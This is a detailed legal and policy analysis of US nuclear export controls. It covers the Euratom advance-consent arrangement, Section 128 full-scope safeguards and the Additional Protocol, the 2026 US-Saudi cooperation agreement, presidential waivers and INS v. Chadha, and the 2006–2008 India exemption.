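They also had a practical concern, because a reprocessing plant takes years to build and needs contracts that run for decades. If the United States could refuse permission for each batch of fuel, nobody could be sure the plant would have enough work. The European Commission feared that consent rights could expand unpredictably and undermine the long-term stability the industry needed. Nuclear power supplied 35 percent of the European Union's electricity, so consent rights affected energy policy as well as trade.

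The Europeans had some reason to worry about how the United States used its consent rights elsewhere. In 1981 GAO found that the executive branch had no long-term policy on approving reprocessing, and that much of the uncertainty would disappear if partners no longer had to demonstrate "an imminent physical need". Under such a test, a utility could not get approval simply because it had decided that recycling was the best use of its fuel.

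European companies also objected during the negotiations that the United States wanted to attach its conditions to other suppliers' fuel once a utility used it in an American reactor. Section 123 requires this extension, but criteria 4 and 5 omit it. The Commission reported that the Americans finally agreed to leave existing practice unchanged. The Commission also would not accept that Congress could change the cooperation at any time by amending the 1978 Act, and it obtained an article meant to protect Euratom from such changes.

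Clinton (1995) replied for the United States in *Message to the Congress Transmitting the EURATOM-United States Nuclear Energy Cooperation Agreement* that each side had accepted the same controls. He wrote that these did not imply distrust and were not meant to interfere with fuel choices, "which are for each Party to determine for itself". He described the controls as an important norm for peaceful nuclear trade.

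The argument about a norm is the stronger part of this reply. Separated plutonium is much easier to divert than plutonium in spent fuel, so the United States had good reason to want a say over reprocessing everywhere. If it had permanently exempted western Europe, it would have found consent rights harder to obtain in countries it trusted less. The amounts were also large. The European Union held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium in 1994, and about 106 tonnes of it (31 percent) was subject to American conditions.

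The argument from equal treatment is weaker. The United States had no commercial reprocessing industry in 1995, so a European right to approve American reprocessing had almost no practical effect on it. Whatever the motive, refusing reprocessing interferes with a fuel choice, so the Europeans could reasonably want limits on how the United States would use its right to refuse.

### Advance consent

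The compromise was advance consent, in which the United States approves a type of activity for many years ahead and can withdraw approval only under stated conditions. This fits the wording of Criterion 5, which requires "prior approval" but not a separate approval for each batch of fuel.

The United States moved gradually toward long-term consent in its dealings with Japan. In September 1977, before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, it agreed to let Japan reprocess American-origin fuel at the Tokai Mura plant, which Resources' *Limiting nuclear proliferation* describes as an incentive for a country that shared American non-proliferation aims. In August 1978 Japan became the first country to test the Act's approval procedure when it asked to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing. The United States approved such requests individually until 1988, when a new agreement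 gave Japan thirty years' consent to send spent fuel to Europe. That October, the United States separately approved shipping the recovered plutonium back to Japan by sea.

In the early 1980s, Reagan had offered Euratom approval for up to thirty years, but Euratom responded coolly. Accepting would have meant conceding the right it disputed. By the end of 1994, with the deadline a year away and a waiver ruled out, European negotiators concentrated on improving the terms of such an approval.

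The Official Journal's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996) allows Euratom to enrich American uranium up to 20 percent without asking the United States. Euratom may also reprocess American material, and convert the plutonium or make fuel from it, at any plant on an agreed list. To add a plant, Euratom sends the United States a notice with the plant's name, type, location and capacity, and confirms that safeguards and physical protection will apply. The United States must acknowledge the notice within thirty days and may state only that it has received it. American consent therefore extends to plants that did not exist in 1995, and the United States has no right to veto them.

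Retransfers work through lists of approved countries. For low-enriched uranium, source material and reactors, a country qualifies only if it has made effective non-proliferation commitments and has its own nuclear agreement with the United States. Requests to retransfer items to other countries go through individual review. The two sides also agreed to seek confirmation from each listed country that the items it received would fall under its agreement with the United States, but a country may join the list before it confirms this. This is hard to reconcile with the chain condition, which requires the receiving country to agree to the conditions before the United States approves the retransfer. The best defense is that a country with a suitable US agreement has already accepted those conditions in general terms.

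Clinton told Congress that the United States could suspend its consent to reprocessing if the reprocessing no longer met the criteria in American law, including those on safeguards and physical protection. The European Commission, however, told European governments that the consent was, in normal circumstances, "de facto irrevocable".

The agreement's text is closer to the Commission's account. The US President must personally decide to suspend consent, after Cabinet-level consultation and on "objective evidence" of a serious security threat or a significant increase in proliferation risk. The situation must be at least as serious as the agreement's examples, which include a nuclear test by a non-nuclear-weapon member state, a material violation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a war that severely threatens the security of the plants. Another example is a retransfer to a non-nuclear-weapon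 state without full-scope safeguards, a requirement missing from the chain of conditions in criterion 4. Disagreement over fuel choices can never justify a suspension. If the United States suspended consent on lesser grounds, Euratom could end the whole agreement.

Even during a valid suspension, Euratom could apply the rules of the earlier agreements, which gave the United States no right over reprocessing, to an amount of material equal to its old stock. Given the size of that stock, European plants could probably keep operating for some time.

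The United States thus obtained the legal right that criterion 5 requires and agreed to use it only in extreme cases. This was a gain over the old agreements, under which it could not have objected even after a European nuclear test. But the control that the United States gets under criterion 5 varies widely with what each partner can negotiate. India's agreement also grants consent to reprocess, but only in new plants that India must build for the purpose and operate under IAEA safeguards. An arrangement signed on July 30, 2010 covers two such plants and lets American officials inspect their physical protection. If India wants to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors at any other plant, the two governments must conclude a new arrangement and submit it to Congress.

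The Atomic Energy Act does not require partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing, but some experts would require this of every new partner to avoid these negotiations. The United Arab Emirates made that commitment in its 2009 agreement, which an American spokesman called "the gold standard", and the United States has since tried to persuade certain other countries to do the same.

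## Safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities

The six criteria in Section 127 cover American exports and what a buyer makes with them, while Section 128 covers the rest of the buyer's nuclear program. The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, which contains Section 128, bars exports of reactors, nuclear material and sensitive nuclear technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state "unless IAEA safeguards are maintained with respect to all peaceful nuclear activities" of that state. Specialists call these full-scope safeguards.

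### The wording of the criterion

The requirement covers all peaceful nuclear activities in the country, regardless of size or supplier, including a Russian-supplied reactor, a domestically built enrichment plant or a university laboratory.

The criterion covers only "peaceful" activities. On a literal reading, a government outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could therefore run an openly military plutonium plant without inspections and still meet the criterion, as long as inspectors covered all its civil plants. A non-nuclear-weapon state inside the treaty could not lawfully do this, because it has promised not to make nuclear explosives. The executive branch could still stop the export by judging it harmful to the common defense and security.

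The activities must be "in, under the jurisdiction of, or carried out under the control of" the state. "In" refers to location, so a plant on the state's territory counts even if a foreign company owns and runs it. "Jurisdiction" extends to places outside the territory where the state's law applies, such as a ship flying its flag. "Control" covers a plant that the government runs abroad, so the government cannot avoid the criterion by enriching uranium in another country. A minority share in a foreign enrichment company would probably not amount to control, though Section 128 does not define the word.

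The safeguards must be in place "at the time of the export". A country that hid nuclear work in the 1980s can therefore qualify today if safeguards now cover all its peaceful nuclear activities. If a buyer ends its safeguards ten years after a reactor arrives, the original export remains lawful, and the United States has to rely on other provisions, such as the cutoff of further exports. The requirement applies when each export takes place, not when the NRC issues the license. If the NRC licenses fuel deliveries over several years and the buyer's safeguards lapse after the second delivery, Section 128 bars the third.

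### One inspected reactor and one uninspected plant

Suppose a country called Norland has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It has a large American power reactor under item-specific safeguards. It also has an enrichment plant of its own design, which uses uranium from Norland's mines and which no inspector has ever entered. An American company applies to send Norland 20 tonnes of reactor fuel, a year's supply.

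Section 127 would allow the sale because inspectors can count the fuel going into and coming out of the reactor, and the enrichment plant has no American equipment, material or know-how. But under Section 128, the application fails until Norland opens the enrichment plant to inspectors.

The main reason for the stricter rule is that imported fuel frees Norland's own uranium for other uses. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into an enriched product and a waste stream that still contains a little uranium-235. The amount of natural uranium it needs is:

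natural uranium = product × (product enrichment − waste enrichment) ÷ (natural enrichment − waste enrichment)

For fuel at 5 percent enrichment, with natural uranium at 0.711 percent and waste at 0.25 percent:

20 tonnes × (5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) = about 206 tonnes

By the same formula, 206 tonnes of natural uranium could yield about 1,060 kilograms of uranium at 90 percent enrichment. That contains roughly 950 kilograms of uranium-235, or 38 of the IAEA's significant quantities. Norland could make all of it without breaking any promise about the American fuel. This is an extreme case because it assumes Norland has a large enrichment plant and is short of uranium. If Norland had plenty of uranium, it could fuel both programs without the American sale, so the sale would make less difference.

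Full-scope safeguards would also stop Norland from borrowing uncounted fuel to hide a shortage at the American reactor.

The criterion does not require Norland to close its enrichment plant or join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in 1994, before either had joined the treaty.

### When the criterion took effect

Congress gave existing customers time to adjust and told the President to seek their agreement to full-scope safeguards. The criterion applied to any application filed after September 10, 1979, eighteen months after Carter signed the Act. It also applied to earlier applications if the first export would take place on or after March 10, 1980.

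An exporter who applied in June 1979 and shipped in February 1980 therefore did not have to meet the criterion. If the same exporter could not ship until April 1980, the criterion applied. An application filed in October 1979 had to meet it regardless of the shipping date. Section 128 also lets the President waive the criterion, subject to review by Congress.

### Comprehensive safeguards agreements

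Most countries meet the criterion through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each non-nuclear-weapon state that joins must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all source and special fissionable material in its peaceful nuclear activities. According to the IAEA, 182 states had such agreements in 2024. The NRC's finding is usually simple because officials can look up whether an agreement is in force.

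The treaty requires safeguards on nuclear *material* in peaceful activities, while the slightly different wording of Section 128 requires them on the *activities*. A workshop that builds centrifuges for a civil enrichment plant is a nuclear activity in the ordinary sense, but it may contain no uranium, and IAEA inspectors do not normally visit it under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. A strict reader could conclude that a country with such a workshop fails the criterion.

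The NRC has good reason to accept a comprehensive agreement anyway. Section 128 refers to "IAEA safeguards", and in 1978 the IAEA offered nothing broader. If Congress had required inspections of workshops, no country could have complied. But this argument depends on what existed in 1978, and the IAEA has since developed a broader system.

A comprehensive agreement also leaves inspectors dependent on the government's declarations. It covers undeclared material in principle, because the government must declare everything, but inspectors routinely visit places the government has told them about. The IAEA can request a special inspection elsewhere, but such requests are rare and confrontational. In 1993, it asked to see two sites in North Korea, and the government refused.

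### Iraq before 1991

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969 and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year and found the declared material in order. On paper, Iraq would have met the Section 128 criterion throughout the 1980s.

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors to whom the UN Security Council had given much wider powers discovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq. Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium, mainly by separating isotopes with powerful electromagnets. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter, and other plants were at sites Iraq had never declared. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq had also begun preparing to extract highly enriched uranium from its inspected reactor fuel, hoping to do so between IAEA visits.

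The inspectors had accounted correctly for Iraq's declared material but had missed its secret plants. Section 128 has the same weakness when a comprehensive safeguards agreement is the only evidence that a country meets the criterion. The NRC could have refused to find that Iraq met it if American agencies had known about the secret plants, but they had not grasped how large the program was.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

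The IAEA responded with the model Additional Protocol of 1997, which a government can add to its existing safeguards agreement. NTI, a nuclear security non-profit, traces the protocol to three discoveries of the early 1990s: Iraq's program, North Korea's false declarations, and South Africa's disclosure that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons.

A government with an Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA much more about its program, including research, uranium mines, factories that make equipment such as centrifuges, and relevant imports. It must describe every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can enter any of them with as little as two hours' notice if they are already on the site, or 24 hours' notice otherwise. They can also ask to visit undeclared locations and take samples there to look for the traces that enrichment and reprocessing tend to leave, which are hard to clean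 away.

An Additional Protocol could have exposed the secret work at Tuwaitha directly, since Iraq would have had to account for the buildings that inspectors had never entered. The undeclared plants elsewhere would have been harder to find. Even under the protocol, inspectors cannot search a country at random. They need a reason to ask about a place, such as a satellite image or a suspicious import. A government can also obstruct them, though doing so would alert other governments.

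For a state without the protocol in force, the IAEA concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. With the protocol in force, it can eventually conclude that *all* nuclear material did. By June 2026, it had reached this broader conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others, according to the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service.

Congress has never amended Section 128 to require an Additional Protocol, but it has made it harder for the President to submit new agreements for cooperation with countries that lack one. When the President sends Congress such an agreement, he must include an assessment of its proliferation risks. As AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) explains, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 restricted the submission of that assessment for any country without an Additional Protocol. The President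 can still proceed by sending Congress a report that justifies the omission. The NRC does not apply this restriction to individual licenses.

### China and the 1967 date

Section 128 applies only to non-nuclear-weapon states, which US law defines, using the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's cutoff, as states that had not exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. China first tested one in October 1964, so the criterion does not apply to it.

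China has a voluntary agreement with the IAEA, as do the other four recognized nuclear-weapon states. Nuclear Engineering International notes that inspectors have access only to selected facilities in these countries, and that governments may withdraw material from safeguards as their agreements allow. China also has a version of the Additional Protocol for its civil program, but neither agreement affects its weapons plants.

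An American company can therefore sell China a reactor while China makes plutonium for warheads at other sites, provided the sale meets the other licensing requirements. Westinghouse, for example, supplied the design for four AP1000 reactors that now operate in China. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that campaigns for stronger non-proliferation rules, notes that Congress also made licenses under the original US-China agreement depend on a certification about China's non-proliferation conduct.

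Defenders of this exemption usually argue that full-scope safeguards exist to reveal whether a country is acquiring nuclear weapons, and China already has such weapons. However, the argument about freed uranium applies to China as much as to Norland. If China used American fuel in its power stations, it could use more of its own uranium to enlarge its arsenal, and Section 128 does not prevent this.

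### India

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, more than seven years after the cutoff, so US law classifies it as a non-nuclear-weapon state regardless of the size of its arsenal. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have the same status.

The fixed date in this definition removes an incentive to test nuclear weapons, though it makes the definition look like a legal fiction. If the definition depended on actual weapons, a country could escape full-scope safeguards by testing a bomb, and would then find it easier to buy American reactors than a country that had kept its promises.

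India fails the criterion under any interpretation. It keeps some of its power reactors and other civil plants outside IAEA safeguards, and generating electricity for the public is a peaceful activity. The United States can export reactors to India only because Congress created a special exemption.

India has an Additional Protocol, though critics consider it a weak version of the model, according to the Arms Control Association. A country can therefore have an Additional Protocol and still fail Section 128, or meet Section 128 without one. The criterion depends on how much of the civil program safeguards cover, so a broad right to look for secret plants cannot make up for a civil reactor that is formally outside safeguards.

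### States with little nuclear material

A country with almost no nuclear material can add a small quantities protocol to its comprehensive agreement. The protocol suspends most of the agreement's detailed provisions as long as the country stays below certain limits, such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. The original version suspended routine inspections and let the government wait until shortly before nuclear material arrived at a new facility to report design information about it. In 2005 the IAEA's governing board adopted a stricter version, which restores inspections and is not open to a country with an existing or planned nuclear facility.

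The IAEA considers the original text inadequate. NEI Magazine reported that the agency could not draw safeguards conclusions for 15 states in 2024 because they still used that version.

It is debatable whether such a state meets the Section 128 criterion. Its comprehensive agreement is in force and covers all of its peaceful nuclear activities, which suggests that it does. But Section 128 requires that safeguards be "maintained", and it is hard to see how the IAEA is maintaining them if it does not inspect and cannot reach a conclusion.

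The problem ends once a power reactor receives fuel, because the fuel far exceeds the limits and the suspended provisions come back into effect. But the reactor itself may arrive years earlier, so under the original protocol a country could import a complete reactor before the IAEA had inspected anything there. The NRC would approve the sale if it relied only on the existence of a comprehensive agreement. It would be more careful to require the buyer to give up the protocol first, and the word "maintained" gives the NRC a reasonable legal basis for doing so.

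### Saudi Arabia's safeguards

Saudi Arabia was in roughly this position until recently. Ahmad (2024), a researcher at King Saud University in Riyadh, described how an Argentine company had built the country a research reactor, which still has no fuel, while its original small quantities protocol remained in place.

According to the IAEA's *Country Factsheets*, Saudi Arabia signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement on June 16, 2005, and the agreement took effect on January 13, 2009. The Arms Control Association, however, wrote that Saudi Arabia finally negotiated the agreement in 2024. The change in 2024 was to the small quantities protocol, which Saudi Arabia and the IAEA canceled effective December 31, according to the IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy* (2024). Saudi Arabia has no Additional Protocol.

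Saudi Arabia now has full safeguards on its declared nuclear material, and on the ordinary reading it meets the Section 128 criterion. Most of the argument about selling it reactors concerns undeclared activities and enrichment, which the criterion does not address.

### The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia

On July 22, 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia announced an agreement for cooperation, which their energy ministers had signed that week. President Donald Trump sent it to Congress on August 24. It would run for 30 years and allow the sale of AP1000 reactors worth tens of billions of dollars.

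The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt an Additional Protocol. A separate US-Saudi safeguards agreement would give the IAEA extra powers at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. Any conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication, reprocessing or related research under the agreement would have to take place at these sites. Saudi Arabia would describe each building and its use, and give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel activities. Inspectors could enter at the same short notice as under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA's governing board must approve this arrangement before any cooperation begins.

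The table compares the three types of agreement, using the Arms Control Association's analysis of the text for the Saudi column.

| What inspectors may need | Comprehensive agreement | US-Saudi safeguards agreement | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice access to all buildings on a nuclear site | Limited | At covered sites | Yes |
| Access to research sites without nuclear material | No | Not outside covered sites | Yes |
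| Access to uranium mines and mills | No | Not if Saudi Arabia runs them alone | Yes |
| Access to undeclared locations | By special inspection | Consultations only | Yes |
| Environmental samples over a wide area | No | No | Yes, if the IAEA's board approves the method |

The agreement could also allow enrichment in Saudi Arabia. The two governments would first carry out a two-year study and then have to agree in writing. A plant that used American technology could enrich uranium to 5 percent, or to as much as 20 percent after a second study. Press reports suggest that the United States might build and run the plant as a "black box" that Saudi staff could not look inside. The plant would still be "in" Saudi Arabia under Section 128, so IAEA safeguards would have to cover it for American exports to continue.

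### The administration's case and its critics

The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the agreement as good for American jobs and exports, and Secretary Chris Wright said it upheld "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation". In a November 2025 report to Congress, the administration had argued that American companies would be at the center of the Saudi program and that the additional safeguards would provide enough verification wherever sensitive cooperation took place, according to a summary by FDD (2026), a Washington research group that criticized the plan. MEES, a Middle East energy newsletter, reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio added in July that other countries could also supply Saudi Arabia and that the United States did not want to be left out.

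Rafael Grossi, who heads the IAEA, gave the plan qualified support. Murphy (2026), in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*, reported his view that an Additional Protocol would be the "ideal setup". But Grossi also said the IAEA's powers over enrichment, conversion and reprocessing would be "very, very similar" to those under an Additional Protocol.

Critics reply that those powers would apply only at the covered sites. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) objects that the IAEA would have no assured access to undeclared sites or to places where Saudi Arabia might develop centrifuges without using uranium. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". The association found no evidence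 that Saudi Arabia had broken its treaty obligations.

The administration's unclassified assessment partly supports the critics. In it, the administration called the crown prince's statements "concerning" and noted that Saudi Arabia lacks comprehensive controls on exports and dual-use goods. Saudi Arabia (2024) had told the IAEA's members that its laws met all requirements for controlling nuclear material and regulating exports. Rubio's earlier position is also awkward for the administration. As a senator, he wrote a bill with Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that would have conditioned any Saudi agreement on an Additional Protocol and a ban on enrichment and reprocessing.

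The administration's best argument is that another country could build the Saudi program instead. If Russia or China supplied the reactors, the IAEA would have only its comprehensive safeguards agreement with Saudi Arabia, without the extra access at covered sites. This argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. The Arms Control Association notes that neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, and that both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group's non-binding guidelines, which the United States helped tighten in 2011, call for an Additional Protocol before such a transfer. They accept other suitable safeguards while a country is bringing a protocol into force, but Saudi Arabia has not promised to bring one into force.

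The critics are right about the main gap in safeguards. The new arrangement would make it harder to misuse a plant that American companies had helped build and already knew well, but it would leave secret plants like Iraq's to the older system. If Saudi Arabia decided to seek a weapon, it would have strong reason to work outside the covered sites.

### Status in December 2026

Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement, which can then take effect unless Congress enacts a resolution against it. *US Democrats look to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal* (Zengerle, 2026) reports that House Democrats introduced one on September 17. Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, introduced another in the Senate on October 15. On December 1 the two senators expected a vote within days, but *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (The Express Tribune,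 2026) describes the resolution as unlikely to pass both houses while Republicans controlled them.

As of December 3, the agreement had not taken effect, but AGSI expected it to later that month. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and the two senators have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions to it. Congress could, for instance, make an Additional Protocol a condition of every export license for Saudi Arabia.

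Trump has also insisted that Saudi Arabia join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. Neither the agreement's text nor Section 128 contains this condition. The NRC could not refuse a reactor license on that ground, although the executive branch could delay the reactor by withholding its judgment on the export.

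## Waivers, exemptions and the effects of Section 128

Saudi Arabia can meet the Section 128 criterion with an ordinary safeguards agreement. A few other countries, especially India, have been unwilling to open all their peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors. Congress provided a waiver for such cases in 1978 and a separate, more generous exemption for India in 2006.

### The waiver step by step

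Under the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*, a waiver begins when the President determines that refusing an export because the buyer lacks full-scope safeguards would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation objectives or otherwise jeopardize the common defense and security. The President then notifies the NRC, or the Department of Energy if the export is technology. The agency may approve the export if it meets every other legal requirement, including the criteria in Section 127.

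The first license for a reactor or for reactor fuel must then go to Congress, along with the President's detailed reasons, the executive branch's judgment on the export, and any opinion from the NRC. The exporter may not ship anything for sixty days of continuous session. As Kerr and Nikitin explain, that count includes weekends but excludes any period when either house has formally adjourned for more than three days. The count restarts if Congress ends its final session, so a license sent in November of an election year might have to wait until March.

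If both houses pass a concurrent resolution against the export during the sixty days, it cannot go ahead, and no other reactors, nuclear material or sensitive nuclear technology can be exported to that country until the next Congress. The ban ends early if the country accepts full-scope safeguards. The President can also ask Congress to reconsider, on the ground that the country has made significant progress or that foreign policy requires it. Congress then has another sixty days to object.

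If Congress does not object, the criterion stops applying to that country. The next license after twelve months must go to Congress for a new review, and this review repeats every year in which the NRC or the Department of Energy issues a license.

Suppose the President waives the criterion so that Norland, the imaginary country with an uninspected enrichment plant, can buy 20 tonnes of fuel. If the sixty-day review ends on June 1 without a resolution, the NRC could also license more fuel, or a new reactor, until the following June without considering the enrichment plant.

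Congressional review covers reactors, other production or utilization facilities, and fuel, but not sensitive nuclear technology. As Section 128 is worded, a President could waive the criterion for unpublished drawings of a reprocessing plant without sending the authorization to Congress, although the drawings could be more dangerous than the fuel.

### The President's other route

The President can also authorize an export under Section 126 after the NRC has declined to license it. In May 1980 the NRC refused to license about 40 tonnes of fuel for India's Tarapur power station, partly because India lacked full-scope safeguards, and Jimmy Carter authorized the export by executive order the next month. Carter told Congress in *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (1980) that the applications fell within the criterion's grace period and that his order set no precedent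 for an exception.

The Justice Department's *The President's Authority to Order Export of Special Nuclear Material* (1980) advised Carter that Section 128 binds only the NRC. To order an export under Section 126, the President must make the same finding that a Section 128 waiver requires, but need not decide whether the Section 128 criterion applies or whether the buyer meets it.

A serious objection was that Section 128 provides that "no such export shall be made" without full-scope safeguards, and that a House report on the 1978 Act stated that the criteria would apply uniformly to all American nuclear exports. The department answered in the opinion that binding the President to the criteria would be incompatible with his power under Section 126, and that members of the NRC had repeatedly accepted this. The answer is persuasive, because a power to overrule the NRC would be worth little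 if the President had to apply the same tests. On this reading, Congress bound the NRC to the criterion but left the President able to depart from it by either route.

An order under Section 126 covers only particular exports, while a waiver under Section 128 can come before the NRC decides and can allow exports to a whole country for a year. Congress can object to either by concurrent resolution.

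### INS v. Chadha

A concurrent resolution passes both houses of Congress but never goes to the President for signature or veto. Carter doubted that Congress could use one to overturn a President's decision. He expressed reservations when he signed the 1978 Act, and repeated them a few weeks later when he sent Congress an earlier order for Tarapur fuel in *Export of Special Nuclear Material to India* (Carter, 1978).

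In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* largely confirmed those doubts. In this immigration case, the Attorney General had allowed a man named Chadha to stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives had canceled that decision by resolution, under a statute that let either house do so. The Court held the resolution invalid. It reasoned that the House had legislated, because it had changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, and that Congress can legislate only by "bicameral passage followed by presentment to the President". The Court accepted that such vetoes might be useful, but held that this did not make them constitutional. By one count the Court quoted, Congress had written 295 of them into 196 statutes between 1932 and 1975.

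Section 128 meets only half of this test, because its resolution must pass both houses but does not go to the President. The Constitution requires that "every Order, Resolution, or Vote" needing the agreement of both houses go to the President, except on adjournment. The Court recounted that the drafters added this clause after James Madison warned that Congress might evade the veto by calling a law a "resolution". Kerr and Nikitin describe the matching provision in Section 126 as "arguably unconstitutional" and say that using it could invite a lawsuit.

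Congress has fixed the same problem in Section 129, which cuts off exports to countries that test a nuclear device or violate safeguards. Congressional review of waivers under that section also once relied on a concurrent resolution. In the *United States-India Nuclear Cooperation Approval and Nonproliferation Enhancement Act* (2008), Congress replaced this with a joint resolution that "is enacted", meaning one that the President signs or that Congress passes over his veto. The Act did not change Section 128.

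### What remains of Congress's check

Congress can still block a waiver by passing a joint resolution or an ordinary bill, but the President who granted the waiver would presumably veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The concurrent resolution that Congress planned to use in 1978 would have needed 218 representatives and 51 senators. Now 34 senators can protect a waiver. A law that let Congress block AI chip licenses by concurrent resolution would have the same defect.

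A joint resolution might also have trouble reaching a vote. The 2008 law lists the kinds of joint resolution that qualify for fast treatment under the Atomic Energy Act: those on agreements for cooperation, waivers under Section 129, and reprocessing arrangements with India. Waivers under Section 128 are not on the list, so a resolution against one would apparently have to compete for time with other bills.

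The sixty-day wait and the report to Congress probably survive, since neither overturns a President's decision. They give committees time to hold hearings and opponents time to press the White House through other legislation. But a court that struck out the veto would have to decide whether the waiver could stand without it. An opponent could argue that Congress would never have granted the waiver without a way to block it. If the court agreed, the waiver would disappear and only Section 126 would remain.

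Congress has a stronger check over agreements for cooperation, which come before export licenses. Section 123 requires any new agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state to include full-scope safeguards. If the President exempts an agreement from this requirement, it takes effect only if Congress passes a joint resolution of approval, whereas a waiver under Section 128 takes effect unless Congress blocks it. India therefore could not get new American reactors without a vote in both houses.

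### The exemption for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that Bush would ask Congress to change American law so that India could buy civil nuclear technology. India had nuclear weapons and did not intend to give them up, and ordinary waivers under Section 128 would have subjected the trade to review every year.

The *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* let the President exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope safeguards requirement, waive Section 128 for exports to India without yearly reviews, and waive parts of Section 129. The Section 129 waiver covered India's continuing weapons work and anything it had done before July 18, 2005, including its 1998 nuclear tests.

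The President first had to determine that seven things had happened:

1. India had produced a credible plan to separate its civil and military nuclear facilities, and had declared the civil ones to the IAEA.
2. India and the IAEA had completed every legal step before signing a permanent safeguards agreement for those civil facilities.
3. They were making substantial progress toward an Additional Protocol.
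4. India was working actively with the United States for a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons.
5. India was supporting efforts to keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from spreading.
6. India was taking the necessary steps to secure sensitive materials and technology, including through effective export controls.
7. The Nuclear Suppliers Group had decided by consensus to permit nuclear exports to India.

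An outsider could easily verify only the second and seventh conditions. The others depended on words such as "credible", "substantial" and "actively", which left the President wide discretion. The first condition changed the criterion most, because safeguards now had to cover only the facilities that India itself declared civil.

In the Hyde Act, Congress also limited nuclear exports to India under the waivers. Exports must stop if someone in India makes a significant transfer of nuclear or missile technology that violates international guidelines, although the President can let them continue on several grounds. The NRC may license equipment for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production only for certain multinational or proliferation-resistant projects. All the waivers end if the President determines that India has exploded another nuclear device, and the Act does not let him waive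 that rule.

Congress did not require India to stop making plutonium or highly enriched uranium for weapons, and only made it American policy to encourage India not to increase production. Congress recognized that imported fuel could free Indian uranium for weapons, and required the President to estimate every year how much uranium India mined, how much of it went to explosives, and whether imports had affected the rate of weapons production. These reports might reveal the problem Section 128 was meant to prevent, but would not stop it.

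Bush also weakened one of the limits when he signed the Hyde Act, the prohibition on transfers to India that would be inconsistent with the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. According to the Congressional Research Service (2008), he announced that the executive branch would treat this prohibition and the Act's statements of policy as advisory.

### The suppliers' decision and the 2008 law

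The remaining steps came quickly in 2008. The IAEA's governing board approved India's safeguards agreement on August 1. In early September the Nuclear Suppliers Group, at the Bush administration's urging, exempted India from some of its export guidelines, including the one on full-scope safeguards. Bush sent Congress the agreement for cooperation on September 10.

The normal procedure required at least thirty days of consultation and then committee hearings. Congress set this procedure aside and passed a special law approving the agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the House passed it by 298 to 117 on September 27 and the Senate by 86 to 13 on October 1. Bush signed the law on October 8, and the agreement took effect on December 6.

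The approval law allowed the NRC to license exports under the agreement only after the President certified to Congress that India's safeguards agreement was in force and that India's list of civil facilities was not "materially inconsistent" with the separation plan it had published in 2006. President Barack Obama certified both on February 3, 2010. Congress urged India to sign an Additional Protocol but did not require it.

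The table compares India's exemption with the ordinary waiver.

| | Waiver under Section 128 | Waiver for India |
|---|---|---|
| What the President must find | Refusing the export would harm non-proliferation aims or security | The seven conditions are met |
| Safeguards required | On the exported items and what the buyer makes with them | Also on all facilities India declares civil |
| Review by Congress | The first license, then one each year | A vote on the agreement in 2008, then yearly reports |
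| What ends it | A resolution by Congress, if valid | A nuclear test by India |

In the Hyde Act, Congress reasoned that nuclear trade with a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was in the American interest if that country was a democracy, had a responsible record on exports, and would give more support to American non-proliferation aims. Some of India's civil facilities would also come under permanent inspection for the first time. The main objection is that India obtained the benefits of the treaty without accepting its central obligation, which weakens the case for asking other governments to accept it. Congress partly conceded this by describing the trade as a "significant change" in American policy.

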